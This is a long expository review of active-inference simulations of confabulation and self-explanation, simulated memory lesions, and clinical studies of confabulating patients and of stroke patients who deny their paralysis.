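Parr and Pezzulo designed the simulation without a maze to follow up on something they had noticed in the ordinary run. While answering, the agent became more confident that the reward was on the right, although it had received no new information from the maze. Its only new observation was its own voice saying the reward was there. This is self-generated evidence, which is a system's own words or acts when it treats them as information about what it did or believes.

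Take an agent that believes with probability 0.6 that the reward is on the right. It says "right", because that is the likelier word, and it treats the word as 90 per cent reliable. Bayes' rule gives

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

If it repeats the word, its belief rises to about 0.99. The agent has learned nothing about the maze in the meantime.

The calculation would be correct if the word came from somebody else. A witness who had been in the maze and was accurate nine times in ten would say "right" nine times as often when the reward was on the right as when it was on the left. But the agent says "right" because its belief is above one half, and it would say so wherever the reward was. The word is equally probable whether the reward is on the right or the left, so hearing it should leave the belief at 0.6. The agent instead counts its belief twice, first when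 it chooses the word and again when it treats the word as independent evidence.

The mistake is easy to miss because hearing oneself does tell a speaker what they said, which helps catch slips of the tongue. The error is to treat those words as evidence of what happened in the maze. The agent could have predicted its own word from its beliefs before it spoke, and an observation that someone can predict with certainty gives them no reason to change their mind.

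Parr and Pezzulo suggest, based on this effect, that explaining ourselves may be adaptive because it improves our later decisions. They did not test this, since the agent makes no further moves after it answers, and double counting could just as easily make decisions worse. For example, an agent with no idea where the reward is might say "left", hear itself, and come to believe "left" with probability 0.9. If it were then put in the maze, it could act on that belief without any evidence for it.

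If we give the agent the preference values that van Oostrum and colleagues used for their similar maze, we can work out what it would do. Before it spoke, it would have scored the cue at 2.69 and each arm at 2.60, so it would have visited the cue. After speaking, it scores the cue at only 2.33, because it thinks it has little left to learn, and the left arm at 3.03, so it goes straight to the left arm. If the reward is equally likely to be on either side, half the time the agent will find something unpleasant there and be unable to leave.

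### When one's own words do carry information

People sometimes learn things by listening to themselves. Someone who cannot remember the fourth line of a song may get it by singing the first three. Singing draws on a memory that the person couldn't reach just by thinking, so the line that comes out is evidence of how the song goes. Speakers can learn from their own words if those words depend on the facts in some way that their current belief doesn't already take into account.

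How informative the agent's words are depends on how often they come from such a memory. Suppose again that an agent gives "right" a probability of 0.6. Half the time its speech reports an accurate memory that its slow level cannot reach, and the other half it expresses the slow level's belief. If the reward is on the right, the agent will always say "right". If the reward is on the left, it will say "right" only half the time, when its speech expresses the belief. If the agent hears itself say "right", its belief should therefore rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75, a much smaller increase than the earlier one to 0.93. If it hears itself say "left", it should abandon its belief in "right" altogether, because only the memory could have produced that word.

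Parr and Pezzulo's agent therefore needs to represent where its words come from, but it has no way to do so. If it did, it could assign high precision to its own speech when reporting a memory and zero precision when guessing.

In the later model by Parr and colleagues, an agent's own words restored a weak memory. They recast the maze as a walk with a fork, where one path leads home and the other is flooded, and replaced the cue with a signpost. In one simulation, they weakened the connection between the slow level and the fast beliefs about the route, so the agent kept only a vague record of the walk. Halfway through its answer, it heard itself say "right" and became confident again, correctly, that home was on the right. Parr and colleagues take this to show that telling a story can influence our memory of it.

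Giving the explanation may have contributed less than this suggests. In their model, information about the walk can reach the answer only through the slow level, so the agent's speech has no separate memory of it. At best, speaking turned a weak but correct belief into a confident one. If the weak belief had favored left, the same process would presumably have made the agent confident of the flooded path.

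Parr and colleagues also made the slow level lose information from one epoch to the next. By the time this agent had to answer, it had forgotten the question as well. It said it did not know the way home was on the right, so it checked by going right, which is close to the maze agent's contradiction. It then inferred from its answer that the question must have been about its second move, because going right makes more sense as a second move than as a first. In the undamaged run the question was about the first move, so the inference was probably wrong. An agent that reasons this way can make its answer fit better by revising what it thinks it was asked.

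### How much the designers built in

Parr and Pezzulo conclude that insight is constrained confabulation, meaning that an explanation of one's own behaviour is always an inference, which data constrain to a greater or lesser degree. Parr and Manohar later used the phrase as the title of a commentary (2025). The simulations support the idea in one respect, because they produce confabulation without a special mechanism for it. The agent that explains itself correctly and the agent that invents a journey use the same model and equations, and they differ only in whether an earlier epoch supplied any data.

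Parr and Pezzulo's wording is open to objection, however, because if a confabulation is by definition false or ungrounded, an explanation that rests on a good memory is not a confabulation. It would be clearer to say that insight and confabulation are both inferences, and that confabulation occurs when the evidence is missing. This keeps the substance of their claim and reserves the word "confabulation" for the failure.

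It is also a claim about a model they built by hand. They chose the possible reasons, the words for them and the links between moves and reasons, which is partly why the second answer is coherent. They report a single run without the maze, and they did not fit the model to people's answers or compare how often it contradicts itself with how often people do. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce a contradiction and then a coherent false story, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the same mechanism operates in people.

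### No way to say "I don't know"

Parr and Pezzulo's agent had to give a reason because its vocabulary contained nothing else. In Langdon's terms, it has a knowledge error because they removed the maze, but it also has a checking error because they never gave it a way to check its answer. We therefore can't tell from the simulation whether a missing memory is enough to cause confabulation in a system that can decline to answer.

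Parr and Pezzulo acknowledge that leaving out "I don't know" pushes the agent into explaining a task it never did, and they suggest adding that answer as an extension. An agent that could infer its own uncertainty might avoid giving a spurious explanation, and confabulation would then look like a failure to infer what one does and does not know. They warn that such an agent would not be straightforward to build, since people have trouble judging their own performance on even the simplest tasks.

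Adding the words "I don't know" would not be enough, because the agent would also need a rule for when to use them. In the worked example, it could say them whenever no story has a probability above one half. Its best story starts at 0.35, so it would decline to answer. But if the questioner insists on a guess, the agent will say "did not know" and "left", hear itself, and end up with a story at 0.59. That is above the threshold, so the next time someone asks, it will answer with confidence. To be safe, the rule would have to ignore any confidence the agent had gained from its own guesses.

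Even an agent that recognised its uncertainty could not say that it had never been in the maze. "I don't remember which way I went" is different from "I didn't go anywhere", and to say the second, the agent would need a model in which it can be questioned without first being in a maze. Parr and Pezzulo's agent can represent nothing nearer to the truth than a policy of staying in the centre. It assigns this policy a low probability because the centre is mildly aversive and staying there would provide no information.

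Unlike the agent, people can say that they don't know, so we need some further explanation of why they confabulate instead. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that we think a rational person ought to know the reasons for their attitudes, and we confabulate because we want to have met that standard. *Confabulatory explanations* points to a social benefit, since a confident answer makes a better impression on other people than an admission of ignorance. The agent has no standard of rationality to meet and no reputation to protect, so its behaviour shows that a false explanation can arise without either motive. It gives us no reason to think that people lack these motives.

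## Simulated lesions and memory confabulation in patients

Parr and Pezzulo's agent had no maze to remember, whereas patients who confabulate have usually lived through the period they are asked about. Brain damage has broken some link between those events and the patient's answer. Damage to different links might produce different false accounts, and researchers can study this in a simulation by weakening one link at a time.

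### Movements with nothing to join them

Neurologists test coordination by asking a patient to repeatedly touch their own nose and then the examiner's finger, while the examiner moves the finger. Parr, Limanowski and colleagues (2021), in *The computational neurology of movement under active inference*, simulated a version of this test. Their model arm had to touch whichever of three targets was dark, and the dark target changed three times during the run.

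The model has three levels. The slowest level represents which target is dark, where the hand set out from and where it is heading. The middle level divides each journey into short steps. The lowest level predicts the sensations that would arise if a spring were pulling the hand to the next step, and reflexes move the arm until the real sensations match. After each journey, information about the starting point and direction passes back up, so the slowest level can join one journey to the next.

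Parr and colleagues then weakened the link between the upper two levels. The hand still reached every target, but after each change of target it strayed at first, often towards the middle of the triangle. The lowest level directs the hand towards an average of the possible next points, weighted by their probabilities. When the prediction from above is vague, that average can fall off all the planned routes.

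Parr and Pezzulo call this formally analogous to the maze agent's contradictory first answer. In both cases, the fast level can produce a single reach or word but gets no confident prediction about which ones belong together. The arm's problem is a damaged link, whereas the maze agent has an intact link but no memory to send through it. The arm finds the right course from new evidence because the dark target stays in view. The maze agent's only evidence is its own words, so it arrives at a coherent story that is still false.

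A simulated lesion that reproduces a symptom is weak evidence by itself. Mathematicians have proved that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs, as Parr and colleagues acknowledge, so a modeller can always find priors that fit. Parr and colleagues therefore require a single lesion to reproduce several symptoms. When they made the model overestimate how smoothly disturbances change over time, the simulated arm swung like a pendulum after a tendon tap and overshot its targets in a reaching test. Patients with damage to the cerebellum show both signs. Proietti, Pezzulo and colleagues (2026), in *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways*, have since used simulated lesions to explain features of five disorders of skilled action.

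### How a weak link loses information

Lowering the precision of a link makes its predictions vaguer. Suppose a slow state *s* predicts each fast state *x* with probability P(*x* | *s*). One common way to weaken the link is to raise every probability to a power ω and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

P_ω(*x* | *s*) ∝ P(*x* | *s*)^ω

The link is intact when ω is 1. When ω is 0, every fast state is equally likely whatever the slow level believes.

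In an example with our own numbers, an agent has walked home by the right-hand path. In an intact model, the slow belief "home is on the right" predicts the matching fast state with probability 0.98. If ω falls to one quarter, that probability drops to 0.73. After the walk, certainty of "right" at the fast level can then raise the slow level's belief only from 0.5 to 0.73. When the agent answers a question, the belief passes back down through the same weak link, which leaves 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.60, compared with 0.96 for an intact link.

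### Four ways to lose a walk

The later memory model of Parr and colleagues applies this method to the agent that explains itself. A walk with a fork, a signpost and a flooded path replaces the maze. In the undamaged run, the agent goes back to the signpost, takes the right-hand path and gets home. When asked about its first move, it answers that it was unsure of the way and returned to the signpost to find out. Parr and colleagues then damaged the model in four ways.

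| Lesion | Precision affected | Answer about the first move | Replay of the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to encode | Predictions of place, way home and route: too low | Includes the correct word "right", which restores confidence | Probably vaguer |
| Failure to retrieve | Predictions of what the sentence will contain: too low | It knew home was on the right, so it went right | Accurate |
| Failure to attenuate | Vision during the conversation: too high | Largely unaffected | Disrupted by the view of the fork |
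| Failure to retain | The slow level's memory between epochs: too low | It did not know home was on the right, so it checked by going right | Partly preserved |

In our numerical example, the lesion is a failure to encode. The slow level learns little from the walk because evidence travels up the same link that carries its predictions down. After the walk, the agent begins its answer with a belief of only 0.60, and it becomes confident again because it hears itself say "right".

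In the failure to retrieve, the slow level stores the walk well and the replay is accurate. The damage affects the link to the content of sentences, including the word that specifies which move the question is about. The agent therefore correctly explains its second move when asked about its first. The account is coherent and true of the walk, but it is unfaithful as an answer because the agent made its first move without knowing the way. A listener who checked it against the route would find no mistake unless they also remembered the question. Parr and colleagues suggest that a more severe version could resemble a language disorder in some dementias, in which patients keep their grammar but can no longer say anything meaningful.

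The failure to attenuate has the opposite effect. During the conversation the agent keeps some trust in its current view of the fork, which disrupts the replay. After the signpost, the agent imagines itself back at the fork, and it reaches home only later. The answer stays largely intact because the slow level still supplies the words. In this model, then, either the explanation or the replay can be wrong while the other is correct. Parr and colleagues compare this failure with aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, and with the difficulty some amnesic patients have in detaching themselves from the present.

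Because of the retention failure, the agent's beliefs about facts that should stay fixed, such as the first move and the way home, drift between epochs. If a fact with two possible values were preserved with probability 0.8 at each transition, the agent's confidence in it would fall from 1 to 0.80 by the question and 0.68 by the answer. Its memory of the question fades too, so this agent had to infer the question from its own answer.

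Part of the replay still survives because the agent can work out what it would do at such a fork. Going back to the signpost is the sensible first move, so the reconstruction is partly correct. If the agent had done something unusual that day, the replay would presumably still have shown the usual walk. The agent's general expectations can fill in for a memory, and nothing in the replay marks which parts were remembered and which were filled in.

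Parr and colleagues liken the failure to encode to functional cognitive disorders, in which people have memory problems without a matching brain disease, and the failure to retrieve to some forms of mild cognitive impairment. Only the failure to retain produces a muddled story like the maze agent's. Parr and colleagues do not present any of these lesions as a model of confabulation, so we have to make the comparison with confabulating patients ourselves.

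### Patients who live by old habits

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe loss of memory that follows malnutrition, usually in heavy drinkers. Some patients in early reports insisted on leaving hospital to arrange a funeral or return to military duty. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two modern cases with other causes. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm of her anterior communicating artery burst, believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with inflammation of the brain searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court.

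Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which occur in response to a question or a memory test, from spontaneous ones. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces these terms to Kopelman. Schnider describes a syndrome of "behaviorally spontaneous" confabulation, in which patients act on their false ideas, have amnesia and are confused about the time, the place and their own situation. Most of the false ideas come from something real, usually a habit, as with the psychiatrist, who had spent years seeing patients.

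The location of the damage matters more than its cause. Turner, Cipolotti and colleagues (2008), in *Confabulation*, tested 38 patients with damage to the frontal lobes, 12 with damage further back and 50 healthy people. They did not select the frontal patients for confabulation, so the study could also show which kinds of frontal damage occur without it. Every patient who confabulated beyond the normal range had damage to the orbital region, just above the eyes, or to the lower part of the anterior cingulate, nearby on the brain's inner surface. This does not mean that everyone with such damage confabulates.

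Confabulation also depended on the type of question. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe confabulated about their own past, and those with damage to the right confabulated about the date and time. Patients with orbital or medial damage confabulated about both. Some memory impairment seemed necessary for confabulation, but scores on standard tests of executive function, such as planning and self-control, did little to explain who confabulated.

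Schnider places the critical damage in the rear part of the inner orbitofrontal cortex or in regions directly connected to it. The hippocampus, which is essential for storing new memories, is often intact in these patients but sometimes almost entirely destroyed. How much patients can store therefore doesn't determine whether they mistake old memories for present reality.

*Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* extends the search from single regions to networks. It collected published reports of 25 lesions that caused spontaneous confabulation and used brain scans of 1,000 people to find which regions are normally active together with each damaged site. All 25 sites were connected to the mammillary bodies, two small structures on the underside of the brain that Korsakoff's syndrome often damages. The sites were also more strongly connected to the orbitofrontal cortex than the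 sites of lesions that cause amnesia were.

*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, an article in The Transmitter, reports that the neuroscientist van den Heuvel noticed how closely the published networks for psychosis, addiction and depression resemble one another. If the method tends to find similar networks whatever the symptom, a score of 25 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it seems. But the confabulation study also compared its lesions with 135 lesions that caused other symptoms, and the link to the mammillary bodies was specific to confabulation. That specificity is more persuasive than the perfect score.

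### Why patients do not correct themselves

The psychiatrist had plenty of reasons to change her mind. She was a hospital patient, she attended therapy, and whenever she went to see her own patients, there were none. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes confabulating patients as having a strong sense of being right and resisting when others confront them with the truth. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

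Schnider believes that the brain has a filter that normally marks a memory as irrelevant to the present before the person consciously recognises it. The main evidence is a test in which people watch a long series of pictures and say which ones have already appeared in it. They then see the same set again and say which pictures repeat within this second run. Every picture is now familiar, so they need to sense whether they remember it from this run or the last one. Healthy people find this easy, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate perform as well on later runs as on the first. Patients who confuse reality say more and more often that they have already seen a picture in the current run when they have not. As individual patients recovered the ability to do the test, they also stopped confabulating and regained their sense of where they were.

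Recordings of healthy people's brain activity suggest that the filter acts early. A picture familiar from the first run but new to the second produced a distinctive signal after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signals linked to recognition came after 400 to 600. If the filter fails at that early stage, a patient has no reason to doubt the memory when it becomes conscious.

Schnider compares the filter to extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. In one experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target failed to appear. The theory predicts that unmet expectations will do little to correct these patients' confusion, which will clear when the filter recovers.

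Gilboa, Moscovitch and others attribute confabulation to a failure of strategic retrieval, the work of searching memory for the right item and checking what comes up. According to a review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, confabulation led researchers to assign this work to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. If the retrieval account is right, patients should sometimes correct themselves when another person does part of this work, for example by giving a more specific cue or asking them to compare two of their statements. Henry's case shows the limits of such help. He saw that he had something to explain, but his search produced another false memory, that his children were adopted.

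Turner and colleagues found that performance on executive tests explains little about confabulation, which counts against the idea that confabulators are simply bad at checking in general. The finding is less of a problem for a theory about checking memories in particular, since the standard tests may not measure that.

Fotopoulou argues that motives shape the content of confabulations, so that patients with weakened memory tend to recall what they would like to be true. The confabulations that she and her colleagues studied did tend to be pleasant. This suggests that patients should give up an unpleasant story more easily than a flattering one. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points to reports of confabulations with dark content, which count against a general version of the theory. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal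 Reality Filtering* also found that positive emotion did not affect this filtering. Neither result rules out the possibility that a failed filter lets old memories through and motives influence which ones come to mind.

Confabulating patients don't invent an answer every time their memory fails. Asked what they did on 13 March 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, they tend to say that they don't know, as healthy people do. Even a patient who is sure that she has an appointment at court can recognise some questions as unanswerable. This contradicts an older theory that patients invent memories to hide embarrassing gaps, which predicts that they will confabulate wherever their memory fails.

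### Where the simulations fit the patients

The simulations match patients most closely in the effect of talking. Schnider reports that confabulating patients may later recall events they have only talked about as if they had lived through them. The simulated agents do something similar when they treat their own words as evidence. Schnider thinks that the brain mislabels a passing thought as real when storing it, which could happen even if the patient never said it aloud, whereas the simulated agent has to hear the word. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking patients to think about a made-up event silently or to describe it aloud, and testing later which version they remember as real.

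Habit also plays a roughly similar role in the agent and the patients. An agent that fails to retain its walk reconstructs part of it from what it would normally do, and the patients' false beliefs mostly come from routines that were once real. But the agent's general expectations are a poor substitute for memories of a real routine. The psychiatrist remembered an actual job and put it in the wrong decade. The simulated agent has taken only one walk, so it cannot confuse that walk with an earlier one and has no need for a reality filter.

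The anatomical match is less impressive. Parr and Pezzulo note that human confabulation follows damage to connections between frontal, temporal and deeper brain regions, which they take to support their model's structure, but those regions cover much of the brain. The patient studies found confabulation after orbital damage and not after damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and the model gives no particular reason to expect this difference.

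The simulated memory lesions misweight sensory evidence in the opposite direction from Schnider's patients. When the model fails to attenuate sensory evidence, its view of the fork disrupts its memory of the walk. The psychiatrist's beliefs about the hospital around her were instead determined by an old routine. A closer model would give too much precision to the slow level's predictions, or too little to sensory evidence, while the agent was acting. Parr and colleagues mention insufficient sensory precision when they discuss hallucinations, but none of their four lesions reproduces it.

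The patients answered "I don't know" when asked about March 1985, which suggests that despite their brain damage they can still test in some way whether an answer is available. Neither model includes such a test. An agent that answers only when it is confident enough might decline that question and still answer wrongly about yesterday, if its routines made one story about yesterday very probable but provided almost no information about a particular day long ago.

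None of the simulations tests what the theories predict about correction. Each run ends with the agent's answer, so no agent acts on a false belief or meets evidence against its story. Parr and colleagues could extend the failure-to-retain simulation by sending the agent on another walk and having it find the flooded path where it expected home. With its sensory precision intact, it should revise its belief at once, unlike Schnider's patients. If the lesion also made it forget the flood by the next epoch, it might make the same mistake every day, which would look more like the psychiatrist who kept going off to find her patients. Poor retention and poor learning from disappointment could then produce the same behaviour.

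The role of motives is equally untested, although the model could include them. An agent that reconstructs a forgotten walk from what it would have done uses its preferences, so its imagined past should lean towards moves that lead to outcomes it likes. This would bias its stories towards pleasant events even if it had no wish to feel better. This is only a possibility, and the maze agent's second answer, that it had guessed wrong, was not flattering.

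### Precision and the brain's chemistry

To connect the lesions with treatment, Parr and colleagues link different kinds of precision to chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another. On this view, changing a precision is like changing the gain, or volume, of the signals between groups of neurons. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* that many of these chemicals seem to act by changing this gain.

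| Chemical | Precision it is thought to control | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | How reliably hidden states predict what they produce, such as sensations | Changes the gain of visual responses in the brain |
| Noradrenaline | How reliably one state leads to the next | Supports the sustained prefrontal activity that holds information over a delay |
| Dopamine | Confidence in policies | Midbrain activity varies with this confidence in brain scans |
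| Serotonin | Preferences, or signals from inside the body | Acts in prefrontal areas involved in sensing and regulating the body |

The failure to retain would then implicate noradrenaline, which affects how facts carry over from one epoch to the next. More dopamine might counteract a failure to encode, because an agent more confident about what it did should send clearer information to the slow level.

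Acetylcholine is the neurotransmitter most relevant to current treatment, because drugs that slow its breakdown bring some improvement in Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body disease. Parr and colleagues infer that these drugs probably act on the failure to retrieve or the failure to attenuate. An effect on retrieval makes sense in their model, where retrieval fails because a precision is too low. An effect on attenuation is harder to explain, because attenuation fails when sensory precision stays too high, and raising it further should make the replay worse. To improve attenuation, the drugs would have to restore the ability to adjust precision between perceiving and remembering. A benefit for hallucinations in Lewy body disease is easier to explain, because patients may give their senses too little weight to correct what they imagine, and raising sensory precision should help.

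Schnider reports that, on a very hard version of the picture test, healthy volunteers made more false claims to have seen a picture in the current run after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after risperidone, which blocks dopamine. More dopamine may therefore make it harder to reject an out-of-date memory. This is compatible with the idea that dopamine raises confidence in policies, if it does so for outdated policies as well as current ones. But it means that a drug that helped a patient store what they had done could also make them more likely to confabulate.

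Parr and colleagues hope that doctors could eventually use simulated lesions to sort patients for drug trials. If a drug repairs only one kind of fault, its average effect in a mixed group may look small even though it helps some patients a great deal. Doctors would need tests that distinguish these faults. For example, an accurate replay with a wrong answer would suggest a failure to retrieve, but doctors could not detect the replay from the patient's answer alone.

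### A test of attenuation

Parr and colleagues propose a test of the model's claim that people attenuate sensory input while they remember. If the claim is correct, a sound or flash should have to be stronger for someone recalling a past event to notice it, and the brain's electrical response to the stimulus should be smaller. They also predict that the effect correlates negatively with people's ability to form mental images. If the effect is the rise in the detection threshold, their simulated lesion implies a positive correlation instead, because the agent that failed to attenuate vision was the one with disrupted replay. The negative correlation makes sense only if the effect is the size of the brain's response, which should be smallest in people with the most vivid images.

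A higher threshold would not be enough to confirm the model, because any difficult task may make people miss a faint sound. Experimenters would need to compare recall with an equally demanding task that involves no memory of the past, such as mental arithmetic, and check whether thresholds rise more during recall. They could then run the same comparison on patients like Schnider's. If these patients' senses stay dampened after they stop remembering, their thresholds should remain high during everyday activities, which might help explain why the evidence around them in the hospital doesn't change their minds. If their thresholds return to normal, the evidence is reaching them and the fault must lie in how they use it.

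## Patients who deny their paralysis and what changes their minds

Some people whose left arm is paralysed after a stroke insist that they can move it. They fail every time they try, and doctors, nurses and relatives tell them that the arm doesn't work. Unlike the maze agent, which made up a story because it had no evidence about what had happened, these patients have plenty of evidence, yet their belief hardly changes.

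The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 for two such patients (*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*). Doctors now also use it for unawareness of many other conditions, so this one is called anosognosia for hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body). It usually follows damage to the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, report that it affects 20 to 30 per cent of patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Most patients with the condition recover awareness quickly. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014), in *Restoring awareness*, describe a study of 58 patients in which 38 per cent had anosognosia three days after the stroke, 18 per cent after a week and 5 per cent after six months.

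### Explaining why an arm did not move

Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, interviewed two women three days after their strokes. The first said she had moved her left arm. When Besharati replied that it hadn't moved, the woman said she had moved it just now and Besharati hadn't been paying attention. The second woman lifted her left arm with her right hand and counted that as moving it. Asked to clap, she slapped the back of her left hand with her right and said she had done it, but she winked, so it is hard to know how sincere she was.

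Other patients admit that they didn't move and give a reason. Some say they have just walked to the bathroom and are too tired to do it again. ED, an 88-year-old woman whom Besharati followed for two months, said that she could get out of bed but the staff had put bars on it to stop her, and she blamed the chair for her trouble walking. Her explanations would be plausible if she weren't paralyzed. They let her admit that she wasn't walking and still believe that she could, much as Henry could go on believing he had been married for four months by saying his children were adopted.

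Patients' actions can also contradict what they say about their paralysis. Some deny it but behave as if they knew about it, while others admit it and then try to stand up and walk.

### A belief that outweighs the evidence

In *Time to get rid of the ‘Modular’ in neuropsychology* (2014), Fotopoulou proposes that anosognosia is an imbalance between prior beliefs about the body and the prediction errors that should correct them. Someone who has used two arms for seventy years has good reason to expect both to work. After a stroke, that expectation may carry too much precision, or the errors too little.

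Fotopoulou suggests five possible causes of this, and a patient may have any combination of them. Patients can't test a belief by moving a paralysed limb. Damage may weaken the signals from the left side of the body, including the emotional ones. Damage to the limbic system, which includes the amygdala and hippocampus, may impair learning. A loss of dopamine may disturb the precision of errors in general. Some patients may have had rigid beliefs about their bodies before they fell ill. Fotopoulou calls the model speculative and says it still needs proper simulation and testing.

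A single update with invented numbers shows the effect. A patient rates her ability to put on a pair of gloves at 8 out of 10. She tries, fails, and rates the attempt at 1. Her new belief about her ability should be

new belief = old belief + *w* × (attempt − old belief)

where *w* is the precision of the attempt divided by the sum of the two precisions. If the attempt is nine times as precise as the old belief, *w* is 0.9 and her new belief is 8 + 0.9 × (1 − 8) = 1.7. If the old belief is nine times as precise as the attempt, *w* is 0.1 and her new belief is 7.3. She noticed the failure equally well in both cases. Only the ratio of the precisions matters, so her answer can't reveal whether the old belief is too strong or the evidence too weak.

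One weak update doesn't explain why the belief lasts. If each failure counted as separate evidence, a second would lower her belief to 6.7 and the twentieth to 3.2. A patient who needs both hands several times a day should reach 3.2 within a week. Excuses like ED's suggest one reason this may not happen. If the patient thinks a single cause, such as being in hospital, explains all her failures, then twenty failures give her little more evidence than one about what she could do at home, and her belief can stay near 7.3 however often she fails.

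### Before the attempt, after it, and next time

In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) tested whether patients can notice a failure without learning from it. They recruited 26 patients from seven London stroke wards, all with left-sided paralysis after a first right-hemisphere stroke in the previous four months. Eleven had anosognosia and fifteen did not.

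None of the patients could do the tasks, which needed two hands: putting on gloves, holding a knife and fork and pretending to cut a steak, or buttoning a shirt. An experimenter put one of the objects on the table, 30 centimetres to the left or right of the patient's midline, and asked how well the patient could do the task "in your current state", from 0 to 10. The patient then had up to a minute to try, rated the attempt, and immediately made a new prediction. With each rating, patients also said how confident they were, from 0 to 5. After a break of at least 20 minutes, they repeated the procedure with a different object on the other side.

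The side mattered because many of these patients also have neglect, a tendency to ignore the left side of space after right-hemisphere damage. In predictive theories, attending to something means giving more precision to prediction errors about it. Kirsch and colleagues therefore expected patients to notice failures on the left less and learn less from them.

Before trying, the patients with anosognosia rated their ability much higher than the other patients did (P < 0.001, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one). The side of the table made no difference. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed. Their ratings fell sharply (F(1,9) = 19.9, P = 0.002), and by a similar amount on both sides (P = 0.55). Neglect evidently didn't stop them from noticing a failure on the left, at least once the experimenter had drawn their attention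 there.

The new forecasts depended on which side the object was on (F(1,9) = 5.7, P = 0.040). When it was on the right, most patients gave a forecast close to the rating they had just given their attempt, and only three gave a higher one. When it was on the left, most gave a higher one. The forecasts were significantly higher than the ratings on the left (P = 0.003) but not on the right (P = 0.18). The patients can hardly have forgotten the failure, because the experimenter asked for the new forecast without a pause. One patient admitted having just failed with the gloves but said that at home it "would be no problem".

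That remark fits the interpretation of Kirsch and colleagues, who think patients register a failure on the left as a fact about one place and time and don't apply it to what they can do in general. But the experimenter had asked what patients could do in their current state, not at home or next week. So some of them were predicting success at a task they had failed a minute earlier, in the same chair and with the same object.

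### Two stand-ins for precision

Patients this ill can't sit through the hundreds of trials that researchers normally use to estimate precision, so Kirsch and colleagues tried two models that use substitutes for it. Both start from the patient's first forecast and move it a fraction of the way towards the rating of the attempt, as in the glove example. In one model, the fraction is the patient's confidence in the rating divided by the sum of their confidence in the rating and their confidence in the first forecast. In the other, it is 1 / (1 + *ν*), where *ν* is a neglect score from two standard tests, one in which patients cross out lines and one in which they mark the midpoints of lines.

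They then measured the mismatch between each model's prediction and the patient's new forecast. In the table, a Bayes factor above 1 favours a real mismatch and one below 1 favours no mismatch. Values between about one third and 3 are weak evidence either way.

| Model | Object on the right | Object on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by confidence | P = 0.38, Bayes factor 0.34 | P = 0.042, Bayes factor 1.80 |
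| Weighted by neglect | P = 0.17, Bayes factor 0.94 | P = 0.67, Bayes factor 0.46 |

Only the confidence model's predictions for the left side were off by a statistically significant amount, and a direct comparison on that side favoured the neglect model (P = 0.008, Bayes factor 7.0). Kirsch and colleagues conclude that neglect is a better measure of the precision of evidence from the left than the patients' own confidence. This makes sense if the brain sets precision without the person's knowledge.

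The direct comparison is the strongest of these results, but it shows less than it seems to. Each patient has only one neglect score, so the neglect model weights evidence from the left and right equally and can't explain why patients learned more on the right. Another problem is the scale of the scores, which Kirsch and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 100. If those numbers went straight into the formula, even a score of 9 would cut the weight to one tenth, and a score of 50 would cut it to about one fiftieth. The model would then predict that anyone with appreciable neglect would return to their first forecast, which is roughly what most patients did on the left.

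Neglect can't fully explain anosognosia. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, only about half of patients with anosognosia have neglect of the space around them. Kim and colleagues describe a patient who practised with prism glasses, which shift the view sideways. The patient's neglect improved, but the anosognosia did not.

The study is also small. It had eleven patients with anosognosia, one of whom is missing from the comparisons between sides, and each made one attempt per side with a different object. The fifteen other patients couldn't serve as a comparison for learning because they already rated themselves near zero, so they had almost nothing to revise. The difference between sides (P = 0.040) needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

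Kirsch and colleagues also looked for brain damage linked to unrealistic forecasts. High forecasts before the attempt were linked to damage in the supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe, and in the amygdala, hippocampus and pallidum, which lie deeper in the brain. High forecasts after a failure on the left were linked to damage in several of the same areas and in the insula and upper temporal lobe. Both were linked to damage in the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the parietal and temporal lobes to the frontal lobe. Part of this bundle belongs to a network that redirects attention to important events.

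Kirsch and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because it included only 26 patients and used a lenient statistical threshold. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*. They studied 174 patients and linked anosognosia to damage in three systems: the attention network, the limbic system, and premotor areas that monitor movement.

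### A ninety-second video

In 2009, Fotopoulou, Rudd, Holmes and Kopelman reported the first case in which a patient became aware of her paralysis immediately after treatment and stayed aware. LM, a 76-year-old woman, had severe anosognosia after a right-hemisphere stroke. She said she could walk and clap, and said she remembered walking around the ward and washing and dressing herself without help. The researchers filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and showed her 90 seconds of the film. Immediately afterwards, she said she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. A month later she was still aware of her paralysis, and her depression score had gone up.

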